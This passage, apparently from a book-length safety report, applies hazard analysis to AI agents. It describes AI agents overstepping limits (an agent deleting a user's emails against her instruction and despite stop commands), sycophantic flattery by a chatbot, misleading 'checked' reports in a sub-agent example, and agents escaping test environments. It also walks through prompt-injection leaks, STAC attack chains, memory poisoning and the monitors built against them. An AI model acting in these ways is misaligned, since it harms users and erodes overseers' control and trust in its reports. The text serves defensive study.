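No tool had to malfunction for the attack to work. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstration did not use a bug in the connector, which had access to private information because it worked through the user's account. The agent program asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many choose "always allow" and stop watching the calls.

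Whether this is a cross-node hazard depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. If reading issues, opening private repositories and proposing changes are separate nodes, the leak passes through all three. If the whole connector is one node, the leak lies inside it, and a team might find it by asking what data the connector could move from a private repository to a public one. This favors larger nodes, at least when one product bundles many functions.

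Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another. The company sells security tools for agents, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread. But other researchers have found the same pattern. Willison describes a later demonstration in which text hidden on a web page caused Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect passwords and code and send them to a malicious site.

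In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but the scan would probably still miss a salary written in ordinary words.

### Chains of harmless requests

In both leaks, text from an outsider started the chain. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies chains in which the user is the attacker. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to clear out old archives. The last request destroys the only remaining copy. Each request is routine, and an honest but forgetful user could make the same three.

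The researchers used language models to build such cases automatically. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm. A second ran the calls in a simulated environment and corrected any that failed. A third wrote innocent-looking requests for the earlier steps. The agent under test received those steps as a finished conversation, and another model then tried up to three times to persuade the agent to take the final step.

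This produced 483 cases in settings such as banking, travel and office work. Across eight agents, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first attempt and 91.2% by the third. The agents recognised the malicious purpose and refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

The figures are high partly because of the design. The conversation showed the earlier steps as already done, so the agents never had the chance to object to them. When the agents were asked for the final step without the earlier ones, the attack still succeeded in 72.8% of 390 cases, compared with 95.1% for the full method. So the chain added about 22 percentage points, and in most cases the agents would have done the harmful thing without it. The same model planned the attacks and judged whether they succeeded.

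With real file and browser tools, and an attacker who could see only the tools' descriptions, the success rate was much lower than in the simulation, at 35.5%. That was still nearly three times the 12.5% rate on the same tasks for an attacker who improvised without a prepared chain. The comparison covered only 32 tasks and one agent.

Later researchers have tried the method on newer models. In *HASTE*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the published cases on agents with no added defences. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated new cases and made the agents carry out every step themselves from the start. They counted a case as a success only if two judging models agreed that harm had occurred and that every request still looked harmless.

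| Test | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, earlier steps supplied | Eight models, 2024–2025 | 77.8% to 95.0% |
| Li and colleagues, real tools | GPT-4.1 | 35.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues, published cases | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.7% |
| Xiong and colleagues, published cases | GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% |
| Jung and colleagues, every step live | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% |
| Jung and colleagues, every step live | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6% |
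| Jung and colleagues, every step live | GLM-5.2 | 12.4% |
| Jung and colleagues, every step live | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% |

The figures in this table fall from over 90% to under 15% in a year, but much of that fall must come from how the researchers ran the tests, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears in two of them, at 62.7% and 9.6%. Newer models may well be safer too, but we can't separate the two effects using these figures.

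Jung and colleagues also tested their own method, in which the user makes a harmless request and never asks for or authorises the harm. They simulated 914 tools from 30 services and linked one tool to another when the first tool's result could supply something the second needs. This gave 29,367 links, about 3.5% of the possible ordered pairs. Their program then picked a tool that could do damage and followed the links backwards to build a path to it, much as a program can search backwards through a signed graph of a plant from a high level in a drum. The resulting scenarios led to harm in 7.6% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.6% with GLM-5.2.

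Those rates count harm only when both judges agree, and would be 15 to 30 percentage points higher if one judge's verdict were enough. Even by the stricter count, agents from 2026 still do unintended damage while carrying out innocent requests.

### Watching the chain as it forms

A monitor that runs alongside an agent only has to judge the current chain of tool calls, not all 10¹³ possible ones. The simplest such monitor is a standing instruction to the agent itself. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of the whole conversation before every tool call. The attack success rate at the first attempt fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt it had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the instruction.

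A separate monitor did better. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to keep notes on anything relevant to security and to approve or block each call. One of their examples closely resembles the office assistant. A user asks an agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up a contact at another company and email the document to that person. The monitor approved the first two steps and blocked the third, because its notes recorded that the document was confidential and that the recipient was an outsider.

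On an agent running GPT-5.1, the monitor cut the success rate of STAC attacks from 100% to 8.3% and added about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. Attackers who knew how the monitor worked raised the success rate only to 12.5%. The agent still finished 17 of the 18 harmless tasks in the test set (94.4%). Without training, the same monitor blocked every harmless task along with every attack.

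Another option is to change the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools and enforces rules on them. Xiong and colleagues built a system that rewrites the harness after reading about a new attack. Given only a research paper on the attack, the system reduced STAC's success rate to about 19% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 29% on GPT-5.4-mini. With a few example attacks, the rates fell to about 10% and 9%. But results varied so much between runs that a company could not count on the average result.

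### Checking combinations of capabilities

Some of the best-known defences are based on what an agent can do, regardless of the order in which it does it. Willison calls one combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data, and removing any one of them blocks every route for such a leak. Labelling 20 tools with these properties takes 60 yes-or-no judgements, which a team can make in a morning, whereas it could never discuss 10¹³ chains of tool calls.

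Analysts can also use the labels to correct a worksheet. In the office assistant, the mail tool has two of the three properties by itself, because a mailbox contains private data as well as untrusted text. With the message tool added, the assistant has all three, even if it can't search any files. A worksheet could miss this by treating file search as the only source of private data.

Willison prefers this approach to filters, which vendors often advertise as catching 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the filter misses it. Vendors usually fix a reported leak by closing the route through which the data left, but this doesn't help people who combine tools from several companies, because no single vendor sees the combination.

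Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule covers more than leaks because it includes changes of state. For example, an invoice agent that replaces a supplier's bank details changes a record even if it exposes no private data.

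The office assistant has all three properties, and its owners could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from approved senders | Help with mail from new customers |
| Private data | It works without the real mailbox or files | Nearly everything useful |
| Outside effects | It writes only to approved recipients, or a person checks each message | Fully automatic replies |

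Most companies would choose the last row. Meta doesn't measure how many tasks or how much time are lost to the rule, which will depend on the job. Checking 60 messages a day at 20 seconds each would take an employee 20 minutes. A more serious problem is that people stop reading what they approve, as the users who chose "always allow" did. Meta acknowledges this risk, and also that approvals don't suit agents that work in the background.

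Combination checks also raise false alarms. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions and programs for particular jobs. Of 1,520 skills from a public collection, 651 passed a check for dangerous combinations of capabilities within a single skill. The same check flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed only about 18% of the warnings.

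The researchers estimate that about 4% of all pairs carry a real risk. A user who installed 20 typical skills would have 190 pairs. The scanner would flag about 42 of them, of which perhaps 8 would carry a real risk. Users could manage to review 42 pairs by hand, but they may start to ignore a scanner whose warnings are wrong four times out of five.

A dangerous combination of tools leads to harm only if the model uses it. In the same study, researchers asked agents to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted at least the download in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) found consistent differences between five other models and attributed them mainly to how well each model understood and connected the skills' functions. If that is right, a more capable model could be better at assembling a harmful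 chain, unless its safety training also makes it more likely to stop.

The Rule of Two does not cover every hazard. The agent that destroyed the only copy of a document could access and delete important files but read nothing from outside, so it had only two of the three properties and satisfied the rule. Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. The rule also applies to each session separately, so an instruction that the agent saves to memory can take effect in a later session that looks safe.

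### Tracking where information came from

The Rule of Two treats a whole session as safe or unsafe. A finer method tracks each piece of information separately, so an agent can read a stranger's email and send messages in the same session as long as no message contains information it shouldn't. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains CaMeL's design. It uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request, which the system treats as trusted, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, but its output can't add instructions to the plan. An ordinary program carries out the plan and labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the program checks these labels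 against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose an employee tells the office assistant to answer a supplier's email with the delivery date for the order it mentions. The first model plans four steps: get the email, extract the order number, look up the date in the company's schedule, and send the date to the supplier. The email contains an injected instruction to attach the company's price list. The first model never reads the email, so its plan has no step for opening or attaching a price list.

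The instruction could still mislead the second model into returning the wrong order number. The assistant would then look up another order's delivery date and prepare to send it to the supplier. CaMeL therefore labels values as well as fixing the plan in advance. The date comes from a schedule that only staff may read, and the supplier is not on the staff, so a strict policy would block the message.

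A strict policy would also block the correct date, which the employee wanted to send. The company could have the assistant ask for approval, or write a policy that lets each supplier see the dates for its own orders. The second choice is better, but somebody has to record which orders belong to which supplier. In effect, the company has to write down a design intent for what passes between the tools, and the three separate worksheets had none.

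According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with injected instructions, while completing tasks about as well as before. This result is strong, especially since the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording, but it doesn't account for the work of writing and maintaining policies for a real company. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even a restricted form of Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a plan.

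The design also works better for tasks that the assistant can plan before reading the mail, such as replying to a known question. If the employee says "deal with whatever this customer is asking for", the plan depends on the email, and the separation between trusted requests and untrusted text starts to break down.

CaMeL trusts the user, so it isn't aimed at STAC, where the harmful requests come from the user. Li and colleagues make this point, but they think CaMeL's policy checks could still help, for instance by asking for confirmation before a deletion. Such a check would work best if it showed the user that the archive held the last copy of the document. For that, the software would need a record of what had happened two steps earlier.

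All these methods also need a complete list of everything the agent can reach. Someone labelling Copilot's tools in 2024 could easily have left out the display that loaded images, which would have made the trifecta look incomplete. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left the test environments meant to contain them, so an analyst can't assume that even a system's outer boundary will hold.

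## Hazards that build up through memory and users

Because an agent's memory can last beyond a session, a check on one session can miss a hazard that develops over several. Suppose the office assistant can save notes. On 3 March it reads an email from a stranger posing as a supplier, and saves a note of the supplier's supposed new bank account number. On 20 March an employee asks for a list of the month's payments, and the assistant copies the account number from the note into the list. On 31 March a manager tells it to pay everything on the list, and the payment tool sends the supplier's payment to the stranger.

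A reviewer who examined each session separately would find little wrong. No money moved in the first two, and in the third the assistant paid from the company's own list on a manager's orders. The email was no longer in the context window. Each step has its own check, which covers only part of the chain:

| Step | Check | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Filter on new notes | The note's wording | Whether the account number is right, and how the agent will use it |
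| Store | Access rules and expiry dates | Who may read the note, and its age | Who supplied the information, unless the software recorded it |
| Retrieve | Search that ranks notes by relevance | Whether the note concerns this supplier | Whether the note is true |
| Act | The manager's approval | The payee and the amount | That the account number came from an email four weeks earlier |

The best safeguard here is at the last step. If the payment tool accepts only account numbers that somebody has verified by telephone, it doesn't matter what the memory contains. Labels like CaMeL's could also help, but only if the software saves each label with its note.

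Storage also changes how often two events combine. Suppose emails with false bank details arrive twice a year, the company pays this supplier twelve times a year, and each task takes an hour. Without a memory, the false details can affect a payment only if the two tasks overlap. The coincidence formula gives 2 × 12 × 2/8,760, or about once in 180 years. If the assistant saves the details and nobody corrects them, the note is a hidden failure, like the disabled relay at Grangemouth. The next payment after each email then goes to the wrong account, about twice a year.

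*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) counts anything that can influence what an agent decides to store as a possible route for an attack, so developers have more to protect than the save command. Saving less would reduce the exposure, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving freely, which exposes an agent to attack, also helps it with long tasks.

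### Experiments on poisoned memories

In *memory poisoning*, an attacker plants false or harmful records in an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this just by asking questions, an attack named MINJA. The agents ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o and looked up medical records, shopped online or answered exam questions. Each agent's users shared one memory of past tasks. Before each new task, the agent retrieved the three to five most similar records and used them as examples.

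The attacker's questions led the agent to produce and save faulty reasoning, such as a record that linked one patient to another patient's data. When someone else later asked about the first patient, the agent could retrieve that record and repeat the mistake. The agents saved the faulty reasoning in 98.2% of attempts and applied it to 76.8% of the victims' questions. The attack's success rate ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for a shopping agent. In the medical and shopping tests, performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2%, so testing only ordinary questions would have shown almost no change.

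The memories started empty or nearly empty, which helped the attacker. When the researchers raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of medical records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% on another set and in the shopping test.

Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to screen incoming questions. With instructions written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious questions in one medical test and none of the 135 in the shopping test. With general instructions, it caught 53 of the 135 in the shopping test, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in the medical test.

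Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker hijacked an account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks are impractical because they require access to the memory or the agent itself, and an attacker would need a user's credentials to get it. The objection is good for a private assistant but weaker for a service whose users share a memory. Attackers can reach both kinds of system through tool outputs, such as the supplier's email.

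Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, included that route among 1,227 test cases, which they ran on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash. Some cases used a single false note. Others spread the falsehood over several notes, each harmless alone. For example, one might state that a supplier has two accounts, another that payments to the new one clear faster, and a third might give its number. A third group used a note that has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly accounts. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted:

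| Defence | One false note | Several notes together | Note that waits for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check on each new note | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each new note | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten attacks that used one note, but little more than half of those that used several. Like a node-by-node HAZOP, it examines one item at a time. The retrieval defence did better against combinations of notes, probably because the attack fails if even one of them is not retrieved. The combined defence, which works at both stages, left the agents' accuracy on normal tasks almost unchanged.

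Gao and colleagues seem to go too far in considering the waiting notes a structural blind spot for checks made when a note is written. One of their examples tells the agent to copy every month-end financial report to an outside address, which a careful reader would object to when it arrived. The language model that judged each note stopped most of these attacks. Notes that are harmless individually are a more convincing example of such a blind spot.

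### When a summary drops a restriction

Memory can also fail by leaving something out. A long task can produce more text than the context window holds. When the window is nearly full, the software has a model summarise the work so far, replaces the history with the summary and continues. Developers call this *context compaction*.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a probable case in February 2026. Her posts, which Willison reproduces, say that she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She says the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It began deleting emails in bulk, and she told it three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, then ran to the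 computer to stop it there.

The compaction explanation comes from Yue herself, who was not sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, might have missed one, and hadn't worked that part out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her.

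A controlled experiment makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the same kind of restriction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the restriction was missing from the summary.

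But the restriction was missing from 75 summaries in all, so most agents that lost it still deleted nothing. When the researchers repeated the restriction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session they describe in detail, the summary had also changed a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional email, an error that repeating the restriction doesn't correct.

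How often summaries drop restrictions depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted restrictions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Many of those histories were unrelated conversations joined together, so a summariser could reasonably have treated an early instruction as obsolete. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user requirements of all kinds, and the summaries kept 81%. They dropped 36.8% of the requirements about what to leave alone, but only 6.2% of those about what to build.

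Salle and colleagues suggest that summarisers keep what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. The agent can also reread its files to recover what it was building, but a prohibition given in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. Losses accumulate because each new summary builds on the last. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, an average of 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth, even though the summariser had been explicitly instructed to keep constraints. In most of the tests, compacting more often barely changed the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the lost rules.

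The summariser and the agent can also be different models, which makes this a hazard between two parts. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. None broke a rule that was still in the context window, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of trials. Chen then had some models work from other models' summaries. Agents that received GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rules in 7% to 13% of trials, but GLM-5.1 broke them in 53% when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer who tested GLM-5.1 only with its own summaries would have thought it safe, and could then have made it unsafe by switching to a cheaper summariser.

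The obvious remedy is to keep restrictions out of the summary and add them back unchanged after every compaction. In Chen's main test, this brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues' program, which extracts restrictions and stores them separately, kept over 90% of them. Yue could have done something similar by hand by putting the restriction in OpenClaw's memory file, where rules survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent ignored a repeated restriction in 13 sessions, which is a reason to use something stronger for irreversible actions, such as a delete tool that won't run until the user confirms.

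### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Users are part of the system too, because companies train models on their reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users too much *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

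According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

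A signed graph, like the one for the debutaniser, shows why this matters. More agreeable answers bring more approval, more approval brings more reward, and more reward makes the next version more agreeable. All three arrows are pluses, so the loop amplifies a disturbance, whereas a level controller would oppose it. The main reward signal supplied the opposing minus. Thumbs-down ratings are still useful because they usually mean something went wrong, so the weight of each signal matters more than whether it is present.

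OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results, and later called this the wrong decision.

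Testing parts in combination therefore isn't enough if no test measures the harm. The user trial was especially weak evidence because it measured people's approval, which was also part of the suspected cause, so a model that pleased people would do well in it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

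OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, block a release even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try versions early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes directly address the overruling of testers. It's less clear which of the original changes caused the problem, because OpenAI did not publish results from removing them one at a time.

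### Agreement that grows with memory

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect. Later studies found a substantial effect in some models and little or none in others.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, asking it an average of about 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without what the chatbot had learned about each person. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of the user, increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so conversation length alone may account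 for some of the effect.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial memory systems with giving the model the whole conversation. In each simulated conversation, a user expressed a mistaken belief, and the researchers later asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, the rate was 5.7% with the full conversation and between 18.1% and 41.2% with the memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

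The memory systems appear to have saved the user's belief and discarded the correction. Compaction loses information in the same way when it keeps a task but drops the condition attached to it. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% for the memory system Mem0. Two simple changes, saving the assistant's replies as well and summarising the whole conversation, also reduced sycophancy.

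These results probably overstate the effect in daily use, because each memory held only a few notes, all directly relevant to the question. A real user's memory is mostly about other things, as in the study by Jain and colleagues. Still, OpenAI's and Bensal's findings suggest how a loop could form for a single user. The user states a belief, the memory keeps it without the objection, and later answers agree with it, which gives the user a reason to state it more firmly. Neither study followed people long enough to measure the whole loop. Jain and colleagues mention a man who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula, but one case can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

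### Sessions as steps in a procedure

Since a HAZOP node can be a step in a procedure, an analyst could treat an agent's sessions as steps and apply the guidewords for time and sequence. The steps might be giving instructions, saving notes, compacting the history, retrieving notes and acting. Some useful rows would be:

| Guideword and step | Deviation | Possible cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
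| BEFORE + delete | The agent deletes emails before the user approves | A summary dropped the restriction | Make the delete tool require confirmation |
| AFTER + give instructions | The user adds a restriction after the software has saved its list of rules | The software makes the list only once | Update the list with every message |
| LATE + retrieve | The agent uses a bank detail months after saving it | Notes have no expiry date | Verify old details before payment |
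| LATE + stop | The agent receives the stop command after the damage | It reads new messages only between actions | Add a stop control outside the model |

The first and last rows describe what happened to Yue, and a team could have written both without knowing anything about compaction. With the third, the team would catch the false bank account if it treated every new account number as unverified. This is a worthwhile gain for a few hours' work. PART OF is also useful, because applying it to the summary gives "the summary contains only part of the user's instructions", the deviation that Salle and colleagues measured.

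The approach works less well when the order isn't fixed, as with an agent that may retrieve any note in any later session. If its memory holds 200 notes and it retrieves five at a time, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets. A team can ask what happens if one note is false or out of date, but it can't check every set for harmless notes that become dangerous together.

Gradual change is even harder to catch, because reviewers use a guideword to compare one step with its intent, and each step may be within its limits. If a company rejects only updates that raise its model's sycophancy rate by more than 3 percentage points over the previous version, ten updates that each add 2 points would all pass, and a rate of 5% would become 25%. If the company compared each version with the original instead, it would reject the second update. It could test memory in a similar way by replaying months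 of saved notes and comparing the answers with those of a fresh assistant. Both tests depend on someone deciding to measure sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process did not include such a measurement in April 2025.

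## Hazards between sub-agents and other agents

When an agent delegates work, its instructions can leave things out, just as a summary can. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to pay the March invoices but to hold any from one supplier until a dispute is over. The agent divides the job among three sub-agents without mentioning the dispute to any of them. The first lists the invoice amounts, the second checks the list, and the third prepares the payments.

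The first sub-agent misreads an invoice for £1,050 as £10,500. The second correctly confirms that the list adds up. The third receives a "checked" list and prepares every payment on it, including the disputed one. The main agent then tells the manager that it has checked the invoices and that the payments are ready.

Only the first sub-agent made a mistake, and an ordinary test might have revealed its weakness at reading figures. The other two followed the instructions they received. But the manager's restriction was lost, a wrong figure was treated as fact once it appeared on a checked list, and no sub-agent had the job of comparing the list with the invoices. Developers who test each sub-agent separately normally give it complete instructions and correct inputs, so their tests leave out the conditions that cause these problems.

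A restriction is more likely to be lost in a longer chain. If each handover preserves it 95% of the time, it survives five handovers only 77% of the time. A HAZOP team could find this hazard by applying PART OF to the delegation message, as it could with a summary. But to judge the consequence, the team would have to know what the third sub-agent can pay.

### What goes wrong between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, made a widely cited attempt to count such failures. They studied seven popular frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents, and sorted the failures they found into 14 types in three categories. The latest version of their data covers 1,642 recorded runs:

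| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Unclear roles; no rule for when to stop | About 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Information not passed on; conflicting assumptions | About 32% |
| Verification | Wrong criteria for accepting work; stopping too early | About 24% |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, gives the first two shares as 42% and 37%, from an earlier version of the data. It also reports close agreement among the human annotators, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement, after allowing for chance). The categories therefore seem clear enough to use, but the shares depend on which runs the researchers include, and the runs used older models.

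A HAZOP of the individual agents could find some of the problems in the largest category, because an agent with an unclear role has no proper design intent. It would be less likely to find failures in the second category, where two agents can follow assumptions that are each sensible but conflict.

Newer work focuses more on how agents respond to one another's answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in runs where agents worked on a problem over several rounds and got it wrong. A run can have several labels because causes can interact. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting examples. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority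 view. In the other, the later agents in a chain produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, approached the subject from the side of risk management. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, its report on the subject, consider agents that a single organisation configures and controls. Even there, they argue, putting safe agents together doesn't guarantee a safe system. They describe six failure modes:

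| Failure mode | How it arises | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on another agent's error without questioning it | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K units as 105K, and others order materials and book trucks to match |
| Communication failures | Agents interpret the same words differently or lose context | An engineering agent calls a substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that residents can use power normally |
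| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an early view and it hardens into a consensus | A planning panel follows its first speaker's preference for social media and ignores trade shows |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents fail to allow for what others know or will do | One agent orders more games consoles to meet a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% |
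| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the expense of the whole | Agents for different business units reach a compromise that suits none of them |

The illustrations are invented, and the report doesn't estimate how common each failure is. The table is still useful as a checklist, because different failures need different remedies. A more accurate forecasting agent would have prevented the first failure but not the one with the games consoles. There, the forecast was right and each agent responded sensibly to it, but the two responses conflicted, as two reasonable actions did with the gas outlet at Moerdijk.

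### When the reviewer shares the worker's model

Many developers add a second agent to review the first one's work. The review helps less if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a worker gets 5% of its tasks wrong and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses misses 5% of those errors. Then 0.25% of tasks (0.05 × 0.05) end with an undetected error. If both agents run on the same model, the reviewer may miss errors for the same reasons the worker made them. If it misses 60% of them, 3% of tasks end with an undetected error, 12 times as many.

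A separate test of the reviewer might not reveal this. A developer who tested it on errors written by people could correctly measure a miss rate of 5%, because the 60% miss rate applies only to errors made by the reviewer's own model. The shared model is a common cause, much like those that engineers estimate with the beta factor. The reviewer still removes 40% of the errors in this example, so it's worth having, but a safety case that multiplied the two 5% figures would greatly overstate its value.

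The 60% is invented, but researchers have measured how alike models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
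|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But using models from two companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

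More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the leaderboards' answer keys, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. If the rest is real, replacing both the worker and the reviewer with more accurate models would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch.

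These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not miss rates. A reviewer that answers each four-option question itself and compares its answer with the worker's misses an error only if it makes the same one. Suppose the worker is wrong on 5% of questions, the reviewer is wrong on half of those, and their wrong answers then match 60% of the time. The reviewer misses 30% of the worker's errors, so 1.5% of all answers are wrong and undetected. If the errors were independent, and the reviewer were wrong only 5% of the time with a one-in-three chance of matching the worker's wrong answer, 0.08% of all answers would be wrong and undetected.

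Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 real models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a vote tended to favour the shared misconception.

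Similar errors affect how developers choose models, since many use one model to grade others. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer right whenever it would have made the same mistake. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked them wrong on questions it couldn't answer.

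### Cheating that spreads

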